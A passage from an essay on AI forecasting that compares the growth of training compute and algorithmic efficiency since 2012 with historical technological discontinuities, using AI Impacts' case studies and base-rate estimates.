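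But other explanations lead to the same predictions. Researchers may have left machines idle because they lacked the software to combine them, as OpenAI's account of those years implies, rather than because they doubted that scale would help. Or companies may have become richer and more interested in AI. Epoch AI says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. A direct test would compare the chips each laboratory owned with the chips it used for its largest runs.

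Even if the overhang was real, it can't fully explain the growth in compute. Once it was used up, growth should have slowed towards the rate at which hardware improves, plus any increase in spending. Frontier compute still grew 4.2-fold a year, so most of that growth came from increased spending. From 2010 to 2018, frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year. If 4.2-fold is the normal pace, the overhang contributed a factor of about 50 over those eight years. That is a large one-off gain, but total growth over the period was about five million-fold.

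### Can algorithmic progress be compared across 2012?

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method achieves the same result with less computing power. If it began to rise faster around 2012, that would be another way in which AI progress changed.

The best-known study from before the deep learning boom is Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and related optimisation problems, and machine learning. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress in these areas as hardware had.

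Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the least training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of a given amount of compute about 11-fold over the same period. These gains equal 5.5 doublings for algorithms and 3.5 for hardware, so algorithms contributed about 160% as much as hardware, compared with Grace's 50 to 100%.

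This does not necessarily show an acceleration, because the two studies measured different things. Grace studied mostly mature domains, while Hernandez and Brown followed a single task from the point when a new method had just succeeded at it and many easy efficiency gains remained. Their series also cannot start before AlexNet, because it measures the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, and no known earlier program reached that accuracy with any amount of computation. By this measure, the efficiency gain in 2012 itself is undefined, or infinite if the older methods could never have reached that accuracy.

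Thompson and colleagues estimate that halving the error on ImageNet takes about 500 times as much computing power (2⁹, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9). By OpenAI's count, ResNet, the type of network that won in 2015, took about 22 times as much compute as AlexNet. On Thompson and colleagues' estimate, that increase should have lowered the error by less than a third, but the winning error fell by 78% from 2012 to 2015. The comparison is rough because the estimate is based on a wide range of published networks, not on contest winners. Even so, better network designs probably contributed more to the improvement on ImageNet in those years than additional computing power did.

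Newer estimates concern language models, and they disagree widely:

- A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year, using data from 2012 to 2023.
- Ho and colleagues (2025) put the fall at about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

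The highest of these figures measures how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute, so it depends on how efficient the earlier model was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose makers are widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with huge amounts of compute. The commenter expected that excluding them would give a result like those of earlier studies. The objection seems fair, because the drop in compute from an unusually inefficient model, though real, doesn't measure how quickly the most efficient methods improve.

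A deeper difficulty is that an algorithm's value can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique might give a 10% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP but a fourfold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is a real example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale.

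Small experiments show slower gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of each year's public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 20 times AlexNet's total. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the estimates that include much larger models, though different tests and the use of public methods and data may explain some of the gap.

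If gains depend on scale, faster growth in training compute will speed up measured algorithmic progress even without better ideas. That undermines any comparison of progress before and after 2012, because training runs in the two periods differ in size by many orders of magnitude. A fair comparison would need the same task, the same range of sizes and a method that worked in both periods. None of these studies meets those conditions, so whether algorithms began to improve faster around 2012 remains open.

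### Training compute as a measure of progress

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that training compute has become a poor guide to what models can do. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability gains in the past few years, and that pretraining loss reflects a model's abilities much better than total training compute does, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run.

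This seems to contradict Epoch AI, which in 2024 attributed about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. But Kaplan could be right about the recent past and Epoch AI about the decade before, because the share due to compute depends on how fast compute and efficiency each grow. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 13-fold, and training compute accounts for 57% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the share drops to 45%. If a company's training compute also grows only twofold a year, it drops to 28%.

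Kaplan's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which may be unusual. IT之家 reports that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. Kaplan also acknowledged that pretraining loss is a limited measure. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, because later training added abilities that pretraining loss does not measure.

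None of this makes computing power unimportant. Kaplan still called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for the later stages of training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so that a slowdown in one would eventually slow the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

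software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under that formula, four times as much computing power for experiments would almost double the pace of software progress with the same staff. Some apparent algorithmic progress is then a delayed result of experimental computing power that is not counted in any model's training total.

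## Sudden and gradual change in other technologies

AlexNet put ImageNet results three to six years ahead of trend, and by 2022 training compute was about 35 years ahead. Comparing these numbers with those for other technologies helps show whether they are large. AI Impacts has run the same calculation on records such as the height of pyramids and the speed of jet cars, and a few of the results were thousands of years.

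### Jumps of a century or more

The best-known case is the atomic bomb. An explosive's power for its weight is usually measured as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 on this measure in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. That is one doubling every 500 years for chemical explosives, followed by a jump of just over 11 doublings, so on these rounded figures the bomb came about 5,600 years early. The jump is very large whichever baseline is used. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses more detailed data, puts it at around 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with a linear trend or without the early gunpowder figure.

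The jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons came from a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release the energy in the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the vastly greater energy inside the nucleus. AI Impacts thinks this difference explains more of the jump than the chain reaction, which people often credit and which has a natural threshold because it needs a critical mass of material. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 prices, on the Manhattan Project, which took three years to develop a bomb, according to Park (2023) in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*. This left no time for a series of weaker nuclear bombs that would have made the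 increase gradual.

The cost of an explosion shows no similar sudden change. AI Impacts estimates that an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. That price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, so the comparison favors TNT, but it gives no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper per ton of explosive power.

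The transatlantic telegraph replaced ships as the fastest way to send a message between Europe and America. A message had taken twelve days by ship and land (CFR Education, 2017). In August 1858 Queen Victoria's telegram to President Buchanan took sixteen hours, and his reply took ten. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. The cable failed after about six weeks, but a better one in 1866 was a further 1,335 years ahead.

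Telegraphs had worked on land for 14 years by 1858, but a cable that stops halfway across an ocean is useless, so none of that earlier progress could affect the transatlantic record. The 1858 cable was an advance only for shorter messages. The Queen's telegram had 98 words, and Grace calculates that at the same pace a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919, in a modified bomber that averaged 106 knots. Ships had been getting faster for eighty years. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* reports that the steamship Sirius took more than 18 days to cross in 1838 and the Lusitania took under five in 1908. The Mauretania reached 26 knots in 1909, a record that stood for twenty years, according to Shipping Wonders of the World's *The Blue Riband of the Atlantic*.

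AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend. As a rough check, a straight line from the Sirius, which averaged about 8 knots, to the Mauretania rises by a quarter of a knot a year and puts the flight about 300 years ahead. If ships were instead gaining a constant percentage each year, the flight is about 75 years ahead. It was a jump on either trend, but it passes the hundred-year mark for a large jump only on the straight line.

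The jump happened because early aeroplanes lacked range. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and when an aeroplane could finally make the crossing of about 1,600 miles, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Convolutional networks entered the ImageNet contest in much the same way, with years of earlier progress behind them.

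Ballistic missiles are the clearest example of such a threshold. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, and the record before missiles was 288 knots, so any missile that made the crossing would break the record by a huge margin. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and was around 500 years ahead of trend in AI Impacts' figures for military payloads. Grace notes that someone who had followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted this jump.

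Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* finds similar takeovers in the time needed to travel round the world, as aircraft replaced ships and trains and a rocket replaced aircraft. The size of the jump again depends on the scale. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. The trend in hours would soon have predicted negative journey times.

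Some jumps needed no new physics and little new engineering. In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 120 km away with the Paris Gun, whose shells rose to 42 km, a height that the earlier trend would not have reached for another 227 years. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought one worth building.

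### Superconductors, from raw temperatures to years

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists have been trying to raise that temperature since 1911. The record of the highest temperatures reached is short enough to cover in full, and it includes both a jump and a period of faster growth. The temperatures that follow are for materials at normal pressure.

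| Year | Record (kelvin) | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 4.2 | Mercury |
| 1941 | 16 | Niobium nitride |
| 1974 | 23.2 | A niobium–germanium alloy |
| 1986 | 35 | The first cuprate |
| 1987 | 93 | YBCO, another cuprate |
| 1993 | 133 | A mercury-based cuprate |
| 2026 | 151 | The same cuprate, after treatment under pressure |

To measure the jump in 1987, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats everything up to 1986 as a straight line. Its slope is

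(35 − 4.2) / (1986 − 1911) = 30.8 / 75 ≈ 0.41 kelvin a year

The superconductor YBCO raised the record temperature for superconductivity from 35 to 93 kelvin in one year. At the previous rate, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years, so YBCO was 140 years ahead of trend.

Two choices behind that figure are debatable. The material of 1986 belongs to the same family as YBCO, so it might be fairer to end the baseline in 1974. The slope is then 0.30 kelvin a year, and the jump grows to about 218 years. The baseline could also be exponential instead of linear. The record grew by an average of 2.8% a year up to 1986, and on that trend YBCO was only 34 years ahead. A straight line seems better, because the record's growth was not accelerating before the cuprates. It rose by 0.39 kelvin a year up to 1941 and by 0.22 kelvin a year from then until 1974.

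The jump surprised theorists as well. The standard theory of superconductivity, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin, and cuprates, which are ceramics containing copper and oxygen, were an unlikely place to look for it. The first cuprate superconductor beat the old record by 12 kelvin, which put it 26 years ahead of trend. Its main effect was to show other laboratories where to search, and they found YBCO within a year.

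AI Impacts reports that progress then went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The records in the table rise even faster from 1987 to 1993, by 6.7 kelvin a year. The record at normal pressure then stood for more than three decades, until Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) reported 151 kelvin in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed a cuprate between diamonds and suddenly released the pressure, which traps the atoms before they can settle back into their usual arrangement, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. The state is fragile, and one sample's superconducting temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after the team warmed the sample to room temperature.

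Between 1993 and 2026 the record rose by an average of 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the pace before 1986. It was 232 years ahead of the pre-1986 linear trend in 1993 and 242 years ahead in 2026. If the growth rate had changed permanently, that lead would have grown much more. In hindsight, the cuprates produced one very large jump spread over seven years, although an observer in 1993 would have had good reason to report a new rate of progress.

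This conclusion applies only at normal pressure. If samples under pressure are included, the record rose from 164 kelvin in 1994 to 260 kelvin in 2019, or 3.8 kelvin a year, and much of the faster pace continued.

### Faster growth and how long it lasted

Other records also sped up sharply, and they are the closest parallels to the change in training compute around 2010. The figures are from AI Impacts, except that the duration for superconductors accounts for the later record.

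| Metric | Earlier pace | Later pace | Jump at the change (years) | How long the faster pace lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | unclear | at least 300 years |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 140 | 6 years at normal pressure |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 12 and 13 | about a year |
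| Air speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 | 9 years |
| Brightest artificial light | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | about 1,000, from an unclear trend | at least 65 years |

Book production is the closest parallel to training compute, because in both cases one exponential trend was followed by a steeper one. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1439. Over the three centuries after 1500, the new doubling time of 43 years gives 126 times as many books, while the old doubling time of 104 years would have given about seven times as many.

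It is impossible to tell whether printing also caused a jump. For each date, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* counts the books made in the previous hundred years, with one figure per century before 1500 and one every fifty years afterwards. The series has an apparent jump of 180 years in 1500, but it also has one of 161 years in 900, before Europe had printing presses. Figures a century apart can hide a sudden change or create the appearance of one. Even the evidence for a change in growth rate is weak, because historians estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample that needed many corrections.

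The evidence from prices is also inconclusive. Book prices fell sharply after printing began, but they seem to have fallen by a similar amount about a century earlier, when paper probably replaced parchment in England, and only 32 price quotations survive from before 1450. It is clearer why book production kept growing. Before the press, the number of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns explain about 60% of the variation in book production. Afterwards, cheaper books gave more people a reason to learn to read, and the larger market allowed printers to cut prices again.

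The land speed record had no such loop to sustain it. John Cobb set a record of 394 mph in 1947 in a piston-engined car. Craig Breedlove's jet car reached 407 mph in 1963, a gain of less than 1 mph a year. The governing body at first refused to recognise the run, partly because the engine did not drive the wheels. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons then built competing jet cars, which reached 413 and 434 mph in October 1964. According to the website Lynceans, drivers set ten records in two and a half years, ending with Breedlove's 600.6 mph in November 1965.

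AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* dates the period of fast growth from the second jet car and does not count the first as a jump. Two later cars were 12 and 13 years ahead of trend, but only because the analysis splits the record into several straight lines. Against a single line through the whole history, no car was ten years ahead. The fast growth of 164 mph a year could not last. It would have taken the record past 1,400 mph by 1970, but Breedlove's last car peaked at 675 mph in the 1990s.

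Jets had raised the air speed record in a similar way a few years before. The Fairey Delta 2's jump in 1956 equaled 19 years of progress at the old pace, or roughly 300 mph. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the faster growth that followed lasted until 1965. The faster growth contributed more to the change than the jump did, adding well over 1,000 mph in nine years, which would have taken about seventy years at the old pace.

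Light intensity is the most extreme case of lasting acceleration. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until 1943, when flashes in argon gas beat the record. It then grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because lasers became more intense. The argon flashes look like a jump of about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace does not count the jump as robust.

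The Egyptian pyramids, by contrast, are an example of sudden change. The height of the tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 metres over 7,000 years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC. Four more pyramids broke the record within roughly a century, raising it to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Because the record grew so slowly, later advances look enormous when measured in years ahead of trend. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures standing at the time.

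The size of the first jump was a poor guide to how long fast progress lasted. Superconductors made a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, then improved quickly for only six years, while printing had no identifiable jump but grew faster for centuries. Training compute made only a small jump in 2010, but by 2022 it had kept up its new pace for twelve years. That is already longer than the fast periods for cars, aircraft or superconductors at normal pressure, but far shorter than those for books or light.

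### Famous inventions without a large jump

Penicillin changed medicine, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no jump of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The steepest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors first treated a patient with the drug in 1941, and American factories were mass-producing it by 1944.

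One reason is that an earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked. Grace concludes that penicillin was not much more effective for patients who completed the treatment, but was far less terrible to take. Other treatments before penicillin included mercury and deliberate infection with malaria. Death rates also respond slowly to a new drug, because they depend on how many patients get treated and how long untreated patients survive. A sudden advance in the laboratory could easily appear as a smooth decline in the statistics.

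Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. AI Impacts has little confidence in this estimate, because two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend. It is more likely that records of other early machines are missing. American cotton production grew as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

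Optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables during the 1980s without disturbing the growth of their total capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also finds no jump of more than ten years in the bandwidth-distance product, which combines how much information a system carries with how far it carries it. The data for this measure start in 1840, so they cover the period of the first Atlantic telegraph cable, which was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic message speed. AI Impacts has since warned of uncorrected errors in these data, but expects the conclusion to stand.

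Particle accelerators progressed smoothly on all three measures that AI Impacts tried, including particle energy. Breech-loading rifles, another suggested breakthrough, fired no faster than some other guns of their time.

AI Impacts suggests that records may improve smoothly because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and can usually find many small ones. This fits the passenger liners, whose owners competed for speed and mostly gained it a little at a time. It also fits nuclear weapons, where energy per weight jumped but cost did not. But the explanation is incomplete, because drivers and pilots cared about little except speed, and their records still jumped.

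### Warships and the choice of curve

The size of British warships is the hardest of these cases to judge. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the largest ships of the Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. Their tonnage (here an old measure of cargo capacity) has eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against a trend that is linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, but none when measured against a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

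HMS Warrior, launched in 1860, made the biggest of the eleven jumps. Tonnage had grown by 0.46% a year, from 1,522 tons for the first ship in the series, in 1637, to the previous record of 4,236 tons. Warrior had 6,039 tons, an increase that would have taken 77 years at that rate. If growth is measured only from 1804, when the exponential part of the trend begins, the rate is 0.92% a year and the jump is equivalent to 39 years of growth.

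For the hyperbola, AI Impacts assumes that 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line. It fell from 2.84 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 1637 to 1.32 × 10⁻¹¹ just before Warrior, or by 1.21 × 10⁻¹² a year. Warrior lowered it by another 8.6 × 10⁻¹², so the jump is

8.6 × 10⁻¹² / 1.21 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 7 years

The result depends heavily on the cube. With an ordinary hyperbola, in which 1/tonnage falls linearly, Warrior is about 37 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts chose the cube because it fitted the whole series, including Warrior.

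Here too it is fairer to fit the curves to early ships only. The two below pass through the records of 1637 and 1786.

| Year | Largest ship (tons) | Exponential forecast | Cubed hyperbola forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 2,530 | 2,271 | 2,375 |
| 1839 | 3,104 | 2,470 | 3,188 |
| 1852 | 3,759 | 2,548 | 4,091 |
| 1859 | 4,116 | 2,591 | 5,551 |
| 1860 | 6,039 | 2,597 | 6,015 |

The hyperbola does far better, although its near-perfect forecast for 1860 is partly luck, since its forecast for the year before was 35% too high. It is also sensitive to which record it is fitted to. If the 1765 record (HMS Victory) is used instead of the 1786 one, the curve reaches infinity in 1837, when the largest ship was still under 2,700 tons. No version could work for long, because each reaches infinity at some date. The one in the table does so in 1863, but the largest ship of 1876 had 8,946 tons.

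The history of the ships gives some support to each reading. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in three of the ships that count as jumps against the exponential trend, launched in 1795, 1804 and 1839, which suggests that the real trend was steeper than an exponential. But Warrior and her sister ship were the first armoured warships with iron hulls, and the longest wooden warships of the time were already showing structural strain. There is a good case for calling Warrior a real jump and most of the earlier ones results of using an exponential baseline.

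The civilian steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, shows a further problem with hyperbolas. At 22,990 tons by the same measure, it was about 400 years ahead of the Navy's exponential trend. It was only 11 years ahead of the cubed hyperbola, but that curve reached infinity 11 years later, so no ship, however large, could have scored higher. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had gone far beyond market demand, and the ship lost money for years. Even so, no passenger ship in Sempere's data was longer until 1899. The wait was 41 years rather than 400 because ordinary ships kept growing faster than the old trend.

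## How common discontinuities are, and what that implies for AI

The Great Eastern and the atomic bomb show that very large jumps happen, but a forecaster also needs to know how often they happen. AI Impacts measured 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including most of the cases described so far, and recorded every point that was at least ten years ahead of its trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
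|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| A century or more, robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several trends. Alcock and Brown's flight, for example, counts once for passengers and once for military payloads. Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic.

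Fewer than a quarter of the 88 jumps were robust, and the rest departed from trends that were already unclear. Grace reports that all ten trends that looked linear in some periods and exponential in others had jumps, compared with about half of the trends that kept one shape. Some of the 88 jumps probably come from a badly chosen curve, which seems to be true of many of the jumps in the Royal Navy's ships.

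Even so, the total surprised the people who compiled it. They had verified only about five jumps when they wrote AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which called the base rate "extremely low". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than the paper had said, though still not very common.

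### From counts to rates

Robust jumps of more than a century of progress occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per year in each trend, or one per thousand years. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged the rates, so a short record with one jump raises the result a great deal. If one trend covers 100 years, another covers 5,000, and each has one jump, their rates are 0.01 and 0.0002, which average 0.0051. Pooled, the two trends have two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.0004 a year. When AI Impacts pools the years of all its trends, it gets a rate of about 0.0002 a year, though thousands of years of poor early data lower that figure.

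Another option is to count new data points instead of years. About 1.4% of new points were robust jumps of over a century. For AI the choice matters, because new records are frequent. At 0.1% a year, a metric has a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. If it sets one record a year and each has a 1.4% chance, the figure for the decade is

1 − 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 13%

The higher number is probably much too high for AI. A field that improves by 40% a year makes far more progress in a century than one that improves by 1%, so a single step is much less likely to cover a century of progress in the faster field.

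These rare jumps made up a sizeable part of progress. Robust jumps worth more than a century of progress accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and for 38% in trends that had at least one.

### Looking for a random sample

AI Impacts calls its frequencies a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. People suggested most of the cases because they looked sudden, so the share with jumps should be higher than in technology generally. The bound is loose partly because some records cover only a short period and may miss jumps outside it.

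An unbiased estimate would start from a list of technologies compiled for another purpose. The researcher would choose a metric for each by a fixed rule, before seeing the curve, and report how many technologies lacked usable records. The sample would also have to be large. If the true rate is 0.001 jumps per trend per year, a century of data on each of 100 trends would contain only about ten jumps. AI Impacts took about five years to assemble its sample of 38 trends.

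Nuño Sempere tried a quicker version in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors presumably didn't select them for abrupt progress, and read a little about each to decide whether it had advanced abruptly. He judged that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone gives that share a 95% interval of about 13% to 38%.

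Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would survive a closer look and qualify as large and robust. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a researcher at AI Impacts explained how the two studies fit together. The 32% in the table above is the share of promising candidates that turned out to contain a robust jump of over a century. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would become promising candidates in the first place. Multiplying them gives

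0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

which agrees with Sempere's guess. AI Impacts had also studied eight of his 50 technologies and found robust jumps of over a century in three, but eight cases are too few to say much.

The two studies may be counting different things, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The aviation entry in the data table behind the estimate (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*) records a big jump with the Wright brothers, "who were more analytical and capable than any before them". That describes the inventors, not a departure from a measured trend. AI Impacts also leaves out the first step from zero, since every metric that starts at zero has one, and powered flight was partly such a step. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

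A reader objected that the exercise was nearly useless, since anyone who digs through enough archives can make any development look continuous. The reader preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and wondered whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away this way. He still counted wartime radar as a jump, though it improved through several versions, because it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective.

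Sempere also estimated the chance of a big jump in any given year. Among technologies that had one, the first came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have a jump. With a 10% chance that a technology will have one, the overall rate is 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year, but admitted that he had not done so "in a principled way".

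### How common are changes of growth rate?

Both studies count jumps, which could miss the change in training compute entirely. By 2022 training compute was about 35 years ahead of its old trend, but almost all of that lead built up in steps each worth far less than ten years of progress at the old rate.

Grace made a quick count of changes in growth rate. She found a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. Grace cautions that the count needs checking before anyone relies on it.

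Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a metric has been growing by one unit a year, starts to grow by five, and its next record comes three years later. It has gained 15 units, which would have taken 15 years at the old rate, so the record is 12 years ahead of trend. This counts as a jump under the method, although only the growth rate changed. The sample is also biased, because the researchers asked for cases of abrupt progress and probably heard about few trends that merely became steeper. The figure of 15 in 38 is therefore a poor guide to technology in general.

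*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), also from AI Impacts, provides more evidence. One of its four patterns is that progress often speeds up after a major advance. For example, the speed of crossing the Atlantic took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, then doubled twice in under 40 years with aircraft.

Optical fibre is the example closest to training compute. The bandwidth-distance product of telecommunications doubled every six years before fibre and every two years afterwards, yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress in that series. On this reading, fibre brought a large change in growth rate that the count of jumps leaves out. But Korzekwa notes that a single accelerating curve can also fit the whole record of more than 150 years, so the growth rate may not have changed abruptly.

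Another pattern is that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation. Experts also tend to disagree about which methods will work until somebody demonstrates one. Deep learning fits both patterns, since the Swiss group had results on digits and traffic signs before 2012 and the veterans in Florence had doubts. New devices are also usually terrible at first. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for example, was slower than a fast sailing ship. Deep learning fits this pattern less well because AlexNet won easily, though it was far from the first convolutional network.

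Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, drew them mostly from the same biased collection of cases, and gave about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Computer hardware is a clear counterexample to the pattern of faster progress, because Moore's law stayed smooth while the underlying technology changed.

### Features and purposes

Some kinds of metric jump much more often than others. AI Impacts sorted its metrics partly by how closely they track the purpose of the work. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but far from the whole point. Performance measures, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day, roughly capture what the product is for. AI Impacts also separated metrics for usable products from those for basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

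| Kind of metric | Trends | With a jump of ten years or more | With a jump of a century or more | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Physical or technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first and third rows differ greatly, but the numbers of trends are small. If every trend had the same 39% chance of a century-scale jump, a group of six would still have none about 5% of the time. The trends also overlap. Going by AI Impacts' case summaries, tall structures, warships and Atlantic crossings account for at least 53 of the 88 jumps, and one pyramid or skyscraper can appear in several trends.

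Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. An engineer can push one feature very far by giving up others, as the makers of the Paris Gun gave up accuracy and payload for range. This is harder when the measure already includes most of the features customers want.

ImageNet accuracy can be classed as a performance measure or as a feature. For teams in the contest it was a performance measure, because a low top-5 error was nearly their entire aim. For someone who wants to know about AI in general, naming the object in a photograph is one feature among many. The base rate for a ten-year jump is 2 in 6 for performance measures and 13 in 16 for features. The performance-measure rate seems better for predicting a jump, because direct competition on a number should make its trend smooth. AlexNet's result cannot show which classification is right, since a ten-year jump was almost impossible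 in a contest that young.

### Does competition make progress smooth?

Forecasters who accept all these counts can still disagree about AI because they compare it with different things. Astral Codex Ten uses an old name for this, "reference class tennis". One forecaster says that AI will develop slowly because computers took decades of work to become useful, and another says that it will develop fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-destroying in a day.

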